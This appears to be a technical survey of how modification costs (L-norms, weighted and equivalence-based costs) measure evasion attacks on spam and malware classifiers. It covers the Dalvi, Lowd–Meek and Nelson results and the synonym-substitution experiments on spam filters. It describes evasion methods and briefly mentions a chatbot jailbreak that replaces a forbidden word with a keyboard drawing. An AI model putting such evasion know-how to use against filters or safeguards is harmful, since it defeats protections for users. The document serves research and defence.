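# Cost metrics for adversarial changes to text and binary data

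## What a modification cost measures

A spam filter is a classifier, a program that labels each incoming message malicious or harmless. Spammers can alter a message until the filter lets it through, which researchers call evasion. A modification cost, or cost metric, measures the size of the alteration as the distance between the message the attacker wanted to send and the one that got past the filter. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), dates the first such attacks on spam filters to 2004. Its current definition of an adversarial example still depends on a distance, since the altered sample has to stay similar to the original while changing the model's prediction to one the attacker chose.

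The original, also called the ideal instance and written $x^A$, is the input the attacker would send if there were no classifier. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) takes it to be the email that makes the best sales pitch for the spammer's product, and assumes that every change weakens the pitch. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) counts modified words for the same reason, since a heavily altered spam message conveys less of what the spammer intended. For malicious PDF files, it cites file size, because a larger file takes longer to transmit and so infects fewer machines. In both cases, the attacker wants the smallest change that evades the classifier.

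The filter operates on a feature vector, a list of numbers that software computes from the message. In the simplest scheme, the bag of words, the designers fix a vocabulary and give each word one position in the list. That position is a binary feature, which is 1 if the word occurs in the message and 0 if it does not. The list does not record word order. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, described such features as typical of spam filtering and noted that the best malware classifiers often use binary features too. For a program, a feature might record whether the code requests a certain permission.

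We can therefore measure a change in either the problem space, which holds the real messages or programs, or the feature space, which holds the vectors that represent them. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) wrote the mapping from problem space to feature space as a function $\varphi$ and stressed that in most cases it cannot be inverted. Several messages can share one vector. Some vectors also correspond to no message: if one feature records the word "money" and another records any word about money, no text can have the first without the second. Most of the costs in the early literature compare vectors, because vectors are easy to subtract. However, changes computed in feature space often correspond to nothing an attacker could build, a problem that motivates *CaFA* (2025), an attack on classifiers for tabular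 data. The paper attributes much of this problem to violated data-integrity constraints.

### The L-norms on binary vectors

Four formulas do most of the work. For an original $x^A$ and a modified vector $x'$, with the index $i$ running over the features,

$$L_0 = \text{number of } i \text{ with } x'_i \neq x^A_i, \qquad L_1 = \sum_i |x'_i - x^A_i|,$$

$$L_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i - x^A_i)^2}, \qquad L_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x^A_i|.$$

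$L_0$ is also called Hamming distance. The choice among the four metrics matters a good deal when features can take many values. For example, when the features are word counts, one attacker might raise a single count by 3, while another raises four counts by 1 each.

| Change | $L_0$ | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one count up by 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| four counts up by 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

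The concentrated change is smaller under $L_0$ and $L_1$, and the spread-out change is smaller under $L_2$ and $L_\infty$. An attacker who minimises $L_0$ will therefore change a few features, perhaps by a lot, while one who minimises $L_\infty$ will change many of them slightly.

On binary vectors, $L_0$, $L_1$ and $L_2$ all rank changes in the same order. Each difference $|x'_i - x^A_i|$ is either 0 or 1, and squaring changes neither value, so if $k$ features differ then $L_0 = L_1 = k$ and $L_2 = \sqrt{k}$. $L_\infty$ is 1 if any feature differs, so it only separates changed inputs from unchanged ones. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) made this observation in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*. Because $L_0$ and $L_1$ are equal, work on bags of words can move between "Hamming distance" and "$L_1$ cost" without changing any numbers. The equality holds only when every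 feature has the same weight. Lowd and Meek's linear cost allows a separate weight for each feature, so removing the product's name can cost more than removing some other word.

### "win money now"

For example, a spam filter might have a vocabulary of six words: win, money, now, cash, not, and m0ney (spelled with a zero). The spammer's original message is "win money now".

| Message | win | money | now | cash | not | m0ney | Cost ($L_0 = L_1$) |
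|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| win money now | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| win cash now | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| win now | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| win m0ney now | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| not win money now | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Replacing "money" with "cash" costs 2, because it removes one word and adds another. Deleting "money" costs 1, although the reader no longer learns what there is to win. Adding "not" also costs 1, and it can reverse the offer's meaning.

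The cost of the misspelling depends on the filter's vocabulary. Writing "m0ney" for "money" costs 2 if "m0ney" is in the vocabulary, but only 1 if it isn't, because the only change in the vector is then the loss of "money". In that case "win m0ney now" has exactly the same vector as "win now", so any cost computed from the vectors is the same whether the message still makes the offer or has lost it. Retraining can add a misspelling to the vocabulary. Biggio and colleagues describe a spammer who writes "che4p" for "cheap", and a filter that picks up the new spelling when its designers retrain it. Such retraining would double the cost of the misspelling, though it would be no harder for the spammer to write or for the recipient to read.

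Reordering the words ("now win money"), repeating one ("win money money now"), or appending any number of words from outside the vocabulary has zero cost, because the vector stays the same.

In the example, equivalent changes cost too much and damaging changes cost too little. "Cash" serves the same purpose as "money", yet it is as far from the original as anything in the table. If the attacker will accept a cost of at most 1, the synonym is ruled out, but the message that offers nothing in particular and the message that withdraws the offer are both allowed. A defender who tested the filter against everything within that limit would be testing it against spam that no spammer has a reason to send.

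In 2014, Li and Vorobeychik's *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* used the same pair, money and cash, to criticize distance-based costs. They were concerned that these costs are too high for swaps that are easy to make, so attackers stay within their limits far more often than the model predicts and the defender underestimates them. Their equivalence-based cost is lower for such swaps. NIST gives a more extreme example from attacks on chatbots, in which a picture of a forbidden word, drawn with keyboard characters, replaces the word. NIST puts the semantic distance between the two prompts at zero, although a count of changed characters would be large.

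Setting the cost of a change too low has the opposite effect, because the metric then counts useless evasions as successes. Replacing a word costs 2 whether the new word is a synonym or an antonym. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) reports that one neural filter's accuracy on the Enron email collection was 98.56% with no attack, 96.34% under synonym replacement and 98.24% under antonym replacement. Word deletion, which costs only 1 per word, lowered accuracy to 65.35%. Deletion was by far the most effective of the three edits despite its lower cost, but the accuracy figures don't show how many of the shortened messages would still have led to a sale.

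### Four uses of the number

Researchers put modification costs to at least four uses, and the two errors do different harm in each.

A cost can stand for what the attacker is trying to keep low. In the standard model the attacker looks for the cheapest input that the classifier $g$ labels harmless,

$$\min_{x'} \; c(x', x^A) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x') = \text{harmless},$$

and has a cost budget $B$. If even the cheapest such input costs more than $B$, the attacker gives up on evasion and sends the original. Li and Vorobeychik's 2018 paper adds a second kind of attacker, who minimises the sum of the cost and the classifier's maliciousness score, and who may therefore pay for extra changes in order to look more innocent than is strictly necessary. In this role the number ought to follow the attacker's actual economics. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019)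 gives the example that new domain names are cheaper to buy than new hosting servers are to rent, a difference that a plain count of changed features cannot express.

A cost can also limit which attacks an evaluation allows. The attacker then minimizes the maliciousness score while staying within a maximum distance $d_{\max}$ of the original. Biggio and colleagues ran this test on detectors of malicious PDF files, with $d_{\max}$ as the number of keywords the attacker could add, from 0 to 50. Adding five to ten keywords was enough to evade their linear classifier almost every time. The limit in such a test must allow the changes that real attackers would make, such as "win cash now", but the distance doesn't have to describe their motives.

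A robustness certificate proves that no change within a stated distance, called its radius, alters the classifier's decision on a given input. *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) explains how this relates to attacks. Let $c^*$ be the lowest cost at which a model can be evaded. A successful attack shows that $c^*$ is no higher than the attack's own cost, but a lower-cost attack may exist. Only a lower bound on $c^*$ provides protection. For classifiers built from many decision trees, Kantchelian and colleagues computed the minimum exactly. In handwritten digit recognition, these models were the easiest to evade of all those they compared, despite competitive accuracy. Any flaw in the distance measure also limits the certificate. For example, a certificate of radius 1 for "win money now" covers the message with "not" added but does not cover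 "win cash now".

Finally, researchers report a cost as a quality score for attacks they have already carried out. An attack that altered two words in a hundred looks better than one that altered twenty, because readers infer that the text still reads as it did. The $L$-norms are least suited to this use. Pierazzi and colleagues treat a bound on the norm as one constraint, and preserved semantics and plausibility to a human inspector as separate requirements. For programs, they check semantics with a suite of tests, since equivalence between two programs is undecidable in general. They regard plausibility as hard to verify automatically, and earlier work often relied on human judgments instead.

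A cost metric can suit one of these roles and be a poor fit for another. For example, an $L_1$ radius may be worth proving even if spammers don't measure their changes in $L_1$, but it shouldn't be used as evidence that a modified message keeps its meaning.

### When a cost is not a metric

Mathematicians reserve the word "metric" for a distance $d$ that meets three conditions for all inputs $x$, $y$ and $z$:

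- $d(x,y) = 0$ exactly when $x = y$;
- $d(x,y) = d(y,x)$, which is symmetry;
- $d(x,z) \le d(x,y) + d(y,z)$, the triangle inequality, by which a detour is never shorter than the direct way.

All four $L$ distances satisfy these conditions on feature vectors. Squared $L_2$ satisfies them on binary vectors, where it is the number of features that differ, but not in general. For example, going from 0 to 2 gives 4 in one step but $1 + 1 = 2$ by way of 1. Even the Hamming distance fails the first condition when it is measured between messages instead of vectors, as in the "now win money" example.

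Writers on evasion use "cost metric" more loosely, for any rule that gives a modified input a non-negative number, and there are good reasons not to require the axioms. The first axiom fails when the attacker is indifferent to some feature. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) allows some features to cost nothing to change and others to have infinite cost, so that they must stay the same. Symmetry fails when changes are easier in one direction. Biggio and colleagues point out that an attacker can easily insert objects into a PDF file but can hardly remove them without corrupting it. The cost function in *Strategic Classification* (2015), which represents the revenue a spammer loses by altering a message, is asymmetric by design. It multiplies each feature's change by a coefficient, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. With a single feature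 and a coefficient of 2, raising the feature by 1 costs 2 and lowering it by 1 costs nothing.

It is less obvious that the triangle inequality can be dropped, but a realistic cost can violate it too. For example, a rule might assign a cost of 0 to altering one character of a word, since readers hardly notice, and a cost of 5 to altering three. Changing "money" to "m0ney", then to "m0n3y", then to "m0n3v" costs 0 at each step, but changing "money" directly to "m0n3v" costs 5. That seems right, because the recipient sees only the final message, so its cost should depend on its distance from the original and not on the number of drafts in between. The attacker's minimisation does not need the inequality, because it never compares one draft with another.

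The triangle inequality can extend a guarantee from one input to nearby inputs. Suppose a certificate guarantees the same label for every input within distance 3 of a message, and a variant of that message lies at distance 1. Every input within distance 2 of the variant is also within distance 3 of the original message, so the variant has a guarantee of radius 2 without a new proof. This inference would be invalid under the rule for misspellings above.

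## Summed feature differences as the attacker's cost, 2004 to 2012

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Changing feature $i$ from $x_i$ to $x'_i$ costs the adversary $W_i(x_i, x'_i)$, and the cost of altering a whole message is the sum of these costs. Getting a blocked message through is worth a fixed amount, $\Delta U$, to the adversary, and this amount is also the cost budget $B$. The adversary looks for the lowest-cost version of the message that the filter accepts within this budget.

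Their filter was naive Bayes, at the time the usual choice for spam. It gives each word a score, which is high if the word is more common in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the scores, and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Because the score and the cost are both sums, the adversary can work through the features one at a time. Let $\Delta_i(x'_i)$ be the reduction in score from giving feature $i$ the value $x'_i$, and let $F(i,w)$ be the lowest cost of reducing the score by at least $w$ using only the first $i$ features. Then

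$$F(i,w) = \min_{x'_i} \left[\, W_i(x_i,x'_i) + F\big(i-1,\; w-\Delta_i(x'_i)\big) \right],$$

with $F = 0$ once $w$ falls to zero or below. The exact problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly, but rounding the scores to whole numbers makes the recursion fast and costs little precision. The recursion would fail if the price of dropping one word depended on which other words the spammer added.

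In the experiments, a delivered spam message was worth 20 to the adversary, who could alter messages in one of three ways. The table shows how many of 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list got through. The last column is for a second filter, which predicted the adversary's best changes and adjusted its probabilities accordingly. Both filters treated blocking a legitimate message as ten times worse than delivering spam.

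| Scenario | Permitted change | Price | Past naive Bayes | Past the adjusted filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | none | – | 94 | – |
| Add Words | add words not yet in the message | 1 per word | 481 | 93 |
| Add Length | add words not yet in the message | 0.1 per character | 477 | 94 |
| Synonym | replace a word with a synonym | 1 per word | 408 | 164 |

In the synonym scenario, Dalvi and colleagues used synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, to model a spammer who wants to call a product cheap without using words like "free" or "sale". Instead of one binary feature per vocabulary word, they made each position in the message a feature whose value was the word there. A swap then changes one feature and costs 1, where a binary bag of words would count 2. A model of evasion with low-cost synonyms therefore existed ten years before Li and Vorobeychik's 2014 paper, so that paper could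 add a different cost function but not the idea itself. The 2004 cost function was crude, since every listed synonym cost the same and every other replacement was forbidden. Dalvi and colleagues also did not test whether the altered messages still made sense.

The synonym attack was the weakest of the three against naive Bayes, presumably because most words have few synonyms. The adjusted filter handled it worse than the other two.

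Dalvi and colleagues assumed that their costs obey the triangle inequality because an adversary can always reach a value through an intermediate one. This is a good argument if the cost is the labour of editing, but a poor one if the cost is lost sales, as in the example of the misspelled "money". They explain the cost by saying that a spammer won't alter an email so much that it no longer helps to sell the product, which fits lost sales better.

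### Minimal adversarial cost

The adversary in this game knows every parameter of the filter. Lowd and Meek considered that unrealistic and allowed the attacker only queries: the attacker submits a message and learns whether the filter blocks it. At the start the attacker has one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts. The cost of a modified message $x$ is

$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i\,|x_i - x_i^A|, \qquad a_i > 0.$$

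This cost function is narrower than the one from 2004, which could be any function of a feature's old and new values. Here the cost of a change is proportional to its size, and the weight $a_i$, which is large for a word like the product's name, is the constant of proportionality. With binary features, a word in the original can only be removed and an absent word can only be added, so the weights can assign different costs to removals and additions. For example, giving absent words a weight of 1 and present words a prohibitively large weight reproduces the Add Words scenario. Lowd and Meek associate the uniform case, where every weight is 1, with a spammer who wants to "add or obfuscate as few words as possible".

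Lowd and Meek called the lowest cost of evading a classifier, $c^*$, its minimal adversarial cost. An attacker who cannot find an input at this cost may settle for one within a factor $k$ of it. Lowd and Meek asked when an attacker can always find such an input with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features.

The number of queries an attacker needs depends on both the classifier and the cost function. If every message costs the same, the attacker needs none, because the accepted message they already have is optimal.

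### One feature is enough when features are continuous

Suppose a linear filter blocks a message when $\sum_i w_i x_i > T$, and the original message exceeds the threshold by $g$. If features can take any real value, the attacker can bring the score down to $T$ by changing feature $i$ alone by $g/|w_i|$, at a cost of $a_i\,g/|w_i|$, where $a_i$ is the cost per unit change in that feature. The cost is lowest for the feature with the largest $|w_i|/a_i$.

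For example, suppose the gap is 6, and two features have filter weights of 3 and 2 and unit costs of 2 and 1. Closing the gap with only the first feature means moving it by 2, which costs 4. Using only the second means moving it by 3, which costs 3. Closing half the gap with each costs 3.5, and every other mixture also costs between 3 and 4. A mixture never costs less than the better single feature, so changing one feature is always optimal.

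This follows from the cost function. If both features had a unit cost of 1 and the attacker minimised $L_2$ instead, the best attack would change them by about 1.38 and 0.92, in proportion to their filter weights.

The attacker does not know the weights but can estimate them. Starting from the blocked message, the attacker changes features one at a time to match the accepted message. The feature whose change flips the filter's decision has a non-zero weight. Starting from a message close to the boundary, the attacker then changes each of the other features until the decision flips again, and the size of the change gives that feature's weight relative to the first one's. With polynomially many queries, this procedure finds an input whose cost is within a factor $1+\epsilon$ of the minimum, for any $\epsilon > 0$ and any positive cost coefficients.

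The result relies on changing a single feature as much as necessary. If we treated word counts as continuous, the lowest-cost evasion might be the original message followed by one innocuous word repeated two hundred times, because a linear cost increases by the same amount with each repetition.

### Binary features and the factor of two

A binary feature can only switch between 0 and 1, so the attacker usually has to combine several changes. Lowd and Meek showed that even deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the filter's decision is NP-complete. Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to exactly a given target. We can turn any such problem into a filter by using the numbers as weights and the target as the threshold, and adding one more feature with a weight of, say, 0.5. This extra feature tips the decision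 only if the others already add up to exactly the target. With weights 3, 5 and 8, it can matter if the threshold is 11, because $3+8=11$, but not if the threshold is 10, because no combination of the weights adds up to 10. A fast method for deciding which features matter would therefore solve every subset-sum problem quickly.

The attacker does not need this knowledge if all changes cost the same. The search starts with the accepted message and lists the features in which that message differs from $x^A$. It undoes any change that is not necessary for the message to be accepted, and it replaces two changes with a single new one wherever the message would still be accepted. Either step lowers the cost by 1, and the search stops when neither is possible. Lowd and Meek proved that the resulting message costs at most twice the minimum.

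To see why, suppose the search has stopped at a message with more than twice as many changes as the optimal one. We can set aside the changes the two messages share. Let $n$ be the number of remaining changes in the search's message and $m$ the number in the optimal message, so that $n > 2m$, and let $R$ be the reduction in score that the remaining changes must supply.

- The $m$ optimal changes together supply at least $R$, so the best of them supplies at least $R/m$.
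- The search's message has no unnecessary change, so any $n-1$ of its changes supply less than $R$. Since $n-1$ is at least $2m$, we can form $m$ pairs from them, and the weakest pair supplies less than $R/m$.

Replacing the weakest pair with the best optimal change still gets the message past the filter and lowers its cost by 1. The search tries all such replacements, so it would not have stopped.

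The search can still miss the minimum. Suppose evasion requires a reduction of 6, and the search has chosen three words that supply 2 each when two other available words supply 3 each. Undoing one of the three changes leaves a reduction of 4, and replacing two of them with one of the better words gives 5. Both fall short of 6, so the search stops at a cost of 3, although using the two better words would have a cost of 2.

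The proof relies on counting changes, so it doesn't carry over to unequal weights, where replacing two low-weight changes with one high-weight change can raise the cost. Lowd and Meek give no comparable guarantee for weighted costs on binary features. For a bag-of-words spam filter, the factor of two therefore applies only if the product's name matters no more to the spammer than any other word.

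### The Hotmail experiment

Lowd and Meek tested the binary search on filters trained with 500,000 Hotmail messages, which the recipients had labelled as spam or legitimate. Their companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, describes the features as words and other tokens from the subject and body, and properties of the message headers. They kept only features that occurred at least ten times, which left almost 290,000 binary features. One filter was naive Bayes, and the other was a maximum entropy model, which also adds up one weight per feature but chooses the weights to separate the two classes as well as possible. At the thresholds used, both filters blocked 10% of legitimate mail, a figure that Lowd and Meek thought was somewhat inflated by inconsistent labels.

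The simulated attacker could change only the English words on one of three lists: a dictionary of 23,000 words, the 1,000 most common in the training data, or 1,000 chosen at random. Each word added or obfuscated cost 1. The search was run 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list, and its result was compared with the minimum cost computed from the filter's weights.

| Filter and word list | Median cost | Highest cost | Median ratio to minimum | Median queries |
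|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, dictionary | 23 | 723 | 1.136 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes, common words | 34 | 761 | 1.105 | 25,000 |
| Naive Bayes, random words | 31 | 759 | 1.120 | 23,000 |
| Maximum entropy, dictionary | 10 | 49 | 1.167 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy, common words | 12 | 72 | 1.108 | 10,000 |
| Maximum entropy, random words | 12 | 64 | 1.158 | 9,000 |

In every setting, at least half of the runs ended within 17% of the minimum cost. The worst run ended 50% above it, while the theorem allows up to 100%. These figures exclude runs in which the attacker never found a feature with non-zero weight, which made up 16.3% of runs for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek expected a real spammer to get round such failures by starting from another pair of emails. The query counts are a more serious problem for the attacker, since each query is an email to a test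 account, though Lowd and Meek pointed out that they had designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse rather than to save queries.

The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes, missing 31% less spam when both blocked the same share of legitimate mail, but it was much easier to evade. The weights in the companion paper help to explain why. They are rescaled so that words totalling $-1$ are enough to get the median blocked spam message through. The most helpful single word had a weight of $-0.63$ in the maximum entropy filter and $-0.13$ in naive Bayes, so an attacker needs at least two words for the first and at least eight for the second. Counting changed words therefore measures a difference between the filters that accuracy alone does not.

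The same count is a poor guide to how useful a given set of words is. In the companion study, random dictionary words made a message look more like spam. An attacker using the most frequent words from 1992 Usenet discussions would have needed about 900 to get the median spam past naive Bayes. With words that were frequent in Reuters news and rare in spam, about 110 would have been enough. When the attacker could query the filter, 30 words got half of the blocked spam past either filter. The minimal cost is a property of the filter, but the number of words an actual spammer has to add also depends on how much the spammer knows.

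Neither study had readers judge whether the altered emails would still sell anything. Under the uniform cost, adding 23 harmless words at the foot of the message and obfuscating 23 words in the middle of the pitch both have a cost of 23.

### Other classifiers and other norms

*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the analysis from linear filters to every classifier for which either the blocked inputs or the accepted inputs form a convex set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. These classifiers include linear filters and anomaly detectors that accept everything inside a sphere and block the rest.

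Weighted $L_1$ works especially well when the blocked set is convex. The inputs that cost at most $C$ form a diamond-shaped region around $x^A$. With $D$ features, this region has only $2D$ corners, each of which changes a single feature up or down. The attacker queries the corners. If the filter blocks all of them, convexity implies that it blocks everything between them, so the minimal cost is at least $C$. If it accepts one, the attacker has an evasion that costs exactly $C$. The attacker can then approximate the minimum by binary search on $C$. With 1,000 features and a minimal cost known to lie between 1 and 1,024, seven rounds of at most 2,000 queries are enough to get within 10% of the minimum. This search never estimates the filter's boundary. For linear filters, a refined version needs fewer queries than Lowd and Meek's method as the required precision increases.

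*Near-Optimal Evasion* treats only $L_1$ in detail. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, whose journal version appeared in 2012, also considers the other norms. For $L_2$ with a convex blocked set, any algorithm that guarantees a cost within a factor $1+\epsilon$ of the minimum needs, in the worst case, at least

$$\left(\frac{(1+\epsilon)^2}{(1+\epsilon)^2-1}\right)^{(D-2)/2}$$

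queries. Even if the attacker is content with twice the minimum ($\epsilon = 1$), this comes to about 1.3 million queries for 100 features and more than $10^{62}$ for 1,000. The $L_2$ region is a ball and has no corners, so however many points on its surface the attacker tests, parts of the ball bulge out between them and might contain an accepted input. The $L_\infty$ region does have corners, but there are $2^D$ of them.

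If the accepted set is convex instead, *Query Strategies* gives a randomised method that works for $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$, with a query count that grows roughly as $D^5$. Of the norms it considers, only $L_1$ has efficient methods for both kinds of convexity at every level of precision.

The exponential bound is a worst case over all classifiers with a convex blocked set, so minimising $L_2$ may still be practical against an ordinary spam filter. If the filter is linear, the attacker can estimate its weights as Lowd and Meek did and then calculate the best $L_2$ change directly.

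The efficient methods also assume real-valued features. A corner of the $L_1$ region usually changes one feature by far more than 1, which is impossible in a binary bag of words, so the factor of two remains the relevant guarantee for the filters in the Hotmail experiment. The search can also lose its guarantee if some features have zero cost, because an accepted input might lie arbitrarily far away along those features.

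### L1 as an edit distance

Nelson and colleagues justified their choice of cost by calling the $L_1$ norm "a natural measure of edit distance for email spam". They added that larger weights can represent tokens that are costly to remove, such as the link the spammer wants people to click. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into another. If we count in whole words and assume that every word is in the vocabulary, the two measures compare as follows for the message "win money now".

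| Modified message | $L_1$, binary features | $L_1$, word counts | Edit distance in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| win now | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| win money money now | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| win cash now | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| now win money | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The remark is accurate for a spammer who only deletes words or inserts new ones and leaves the rest in order. If the features are word counts, it also holds for repeated words. A replacement counts as 2 under $L_1$, which is the most any single edit can change the counts, so $L_1$ is never more than twice the edit distance.

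The $L_1$ cost places no limit on the edit distance, because rearranging the words of a message, however long, has an $L_1$ cost of 0. For example, moving "not" turns "not a scam, free money" into "a scam, not free money", which reverses the meaning with an edit distance of 2 and an $L_1$ cost of 0.

The $L_1$ cost ignores word order, but this is seldom misleading when the filter ignores it too. Reordering words cannot get a message past a bag-of-words filter, so a spammer has no reason to try it. Against a filter that takes word order into account, a spammer could evade detection by rearranging words, and $L_1$ would assign that change a cost of zero.

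### What the sum makes possible

Summed differences were useful in these years mainly because researchers could calculate and prove things with them. Calculating the cost requires only the two feature vectors and one weight per feature. An algorithm can treat each feature separately, which made the 2004 recursion and the 2005 single-feature result possible. The region within a given cost also has few enough corners that an algorithm can test them all.

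Lowd and Meek chose linear costs because they are easy to analyse and still capture interesting problems, but called even the assumption that an attacker has a cost function over feature vectors an idealisation. Dalvi and colleagues thought each player was unlikely to know the other's costs exactly but could plausibly make a rough guess. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that a real attacker would still have to turn the chosen vector back into an email. None of these papers measured an actual spammer's cost weights.

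Additivity also limits what the weights can express. A high weight on "money" raises the cost of removing it, but no choice of weights can lower that cost only when "cash" is added. To assign such a swap a lower cost, a cost function must either include terms for pairs of features or, like the synonym scenario of 2004, use features in which the swap is a single change.

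## Making swaps between equivalent words cheap, 2007 to 2018

In *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters* (2007), Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues tested a program that replaces the suspicious words in a spam message with synonyms. They wanted an alternative to adding harmless words, because filters can learn to recognize a block of unrelated words as a sign of spam.

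In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) considered rewording spam the only trick likely to beat a filter that scores words, but he thought it took a lot of work that spammers' software could not do for them. Misspelling words was easier but had backfired. Graham's filter gave "Viagra" a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" one of 0.9998, since hardly any legitimate email contains the second spelling.

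### Synonyms against three filters

The 2007 program starts from the spam probability of each word $w$,

$$P(w) = \frac{s_w}{s_w + h_w},$$

where $s_w$ is the word's frequency in spam and $h_w$ its frequency in legitimate mail. A word that is three times as frequent in spam has a probability of 0.75. Karlberger and colleagues took these values from a copy of SpamAssassin, an open-source filter, which they trained on about 18,000 spam messages and 12,000 legitimate ones.

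For every word above a chosen threshold, the program looks up alternatives in WordNet, the lexical database that Dalvi and colleagues had used for their synonym scenario. WordNet groups words by sense, so "car" appears in one group with "automobile" and in another with "elevator car". One language tool identifies the word's part of speech, and another estimates which sense is meant. The program also accepts more general terms, such as "motor vehicle" for "car". It then inserts either the candidate with the lowest spam probability or a random one. The random choice varies the wording across a mailing, so filters learn the replacements more slowly.

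An attacker doesn't have the victim's filter, so the method works only if different filters score words similarly. Karlberger and colleagues checked this indirectly by comparing the vocabulary of spam from month to month in three archives for 2006. On average, about 80% of one month's 100 most frequent words were also in another month's top 100, and about 94% were in its top 200.

The main test used 100 spam messages from May 2007. Formatting and every header except the subject line were removed, and any tricks already in the text, such as "Hou=se", were undone. The table shows how many messages each filter let through.

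| Version of the messages | SpamAssassin | DSPAM | Gmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| Synonyms for words above 80% | 30 | 46 | 22 |
| Synonyms for words above 60% | 31 | 53 | 23 |
| Same, with random choice of synonym | 32 | 54 | 21 |
| Synonyms above 60%, plus altered letters | 32 | 56 | 23 |

The swaps more than doubled the number of messages that got past DSPAM, which relies mostly on word scores. SpamAssassin also checks links against lists of known spam sites, and a single listed link could block a message whatever its wording. The swaps still lowered SpamAssassin's word scores. The share of messages with the highest possible spam score fell from 30% to 2%, and the share with the lowest rose from 10% to 25%. Altering letters, such as writing "@" for "a", got at most three more messages past any filter.

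The attack's cost looks high if we count changed features. At the 60% threshold the program tried to replace 36 words per message and found no synonym for 23% of them, so it made about 28 replacements. If no word is repeated, each replacement changes two binary features, for a total $L_1$ cost of about 55. That is more than twice the median cost of Lowd and Meek's dictionary attack on naive Bayes. An attacker limited to a cost of 20 would rule out the synonym attack, even though it keeps much of the sales pitch in place.

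No readers judged the messages, so it is uncertain how much of the pitch survived. In the one message that the paper prints in full, the program changed "lose weight" to "drop off weight", which is passable, but it also changed "weight loss results" to "weight passing results", which reads badly. Elsewhere it replaced "link" with "nexus" and "go" with "locomote". Karlberger and colleagues suggested that a person could pick out the reasonable-sounding versions from the possible variants, which averaged 992 per message.

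### A cost that discounts substitutes

Li and Vorobeychik cited this attack in 2014 and coined the term "feature cross-substitution" for an attacker's replacing one feature with another that serves the same purpose. Their main example was spam, but Unix commands have substitutes too: "cp file1 file2" and "cat file1 > file2" both copy a file, so a detector of malicious scripts that checks for only one of them is easy to evade. According to Li and Vorobeychik, all the work that followed Lowd and Meek had kept some version of the $L_1$ cost, under which an attacker who makes such substitutions exceeds the budget far too soon.

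Their alternative gives every feature $i$ an equivalence class $F_i$, the set of features that the attacker may use in its place. The class might contain synonyms, or words that differ from $i$ in at most $k$ letters. The cost of turning $x^A$ into $x'$ is then

$$c(x', x^A) = \sum_i \; \min_{j \in F_i \,\mid\, x^A_j \oplus x'_j = 1} a_i\,|x'_j - x^A_i|.$$

The symbol $\oplus$ stands for "exclusive or", which is 1 when its two inputs differ, so $j$ runs only over the class members that the attacker has changed. Feature $i$ adds nothing to the cost if at least one of these members has a new value that matches the old value of $i$. If every class contains only the word itself, the formula reduces to the weighted $L_1$ cost.

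Suppose "money" and "cash" are in one class, $F = \{\text{money}, \text{cash}\}$, all weights are 1, and the spammer replaces "money" with "cash". Both features change. "Money" was 1 and "cash" is now 1, so the term for "money" is $|1-1| = 0$. "Cash" was 0 and "money" is now 0, so the term for "cash" is also 0. The swap therefore costs 0, compared with 2 under $L_1$.

We can calculate other cases in the same way. The formula doesn't define the minimum when no member of a class has changed, so the table uses 0.

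| Class members | In the original | In the modified text | Equivalence-based cost | $L_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| money, cash | money | cash | 0 | 2 |
| money, cash | money | none | 1 | 1 |
| money, cash | money, cash | money | 2 | 1 |
| money, cash | money | money, cash | 1 | 1 |
| money, cash | none | money | 2 | 1 |
| money, cash, funds | money, cash | funds | 0 | 3 |

The first two rows correct the problem in the "win money now" example, where swapping in a synonym had a higher cost than a deletion. The third row is hard to defend, because deleting "cash" from a text that also contains "money" removes very little but has a cost of 2, twice that of deleting the only word for money. The formula sums over all features, including those that did not change. "Money" is still in the text, but the only changed member of its class is "cash", whose new value is 0, so the formula adds 1 as if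 "money" had been deleted too.

When all weights are 1, the costs in the table follow a simple rule. If the attacker both removes and adds members of a class, the cost is zero, regardless of how many words change. If the attacker only removes members, the cost is the number of members that the original message contained. If the attacker only adds members, the cost is the number that the original lacked. Adding one harmless word from a class of ten, none of which were in the message, therefore costs 10. The cost of adding a word rises with the size of its class, which can't be the intended effect of a metric meant to lower costs for similar words.

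Restricting the sum to features that changed would fix these cases. Deleting "cash" would cost 1 whether or not "money" was also present. Adding one word from a class of ten would also cost 1, and swapping equivalent words would still cost 0.

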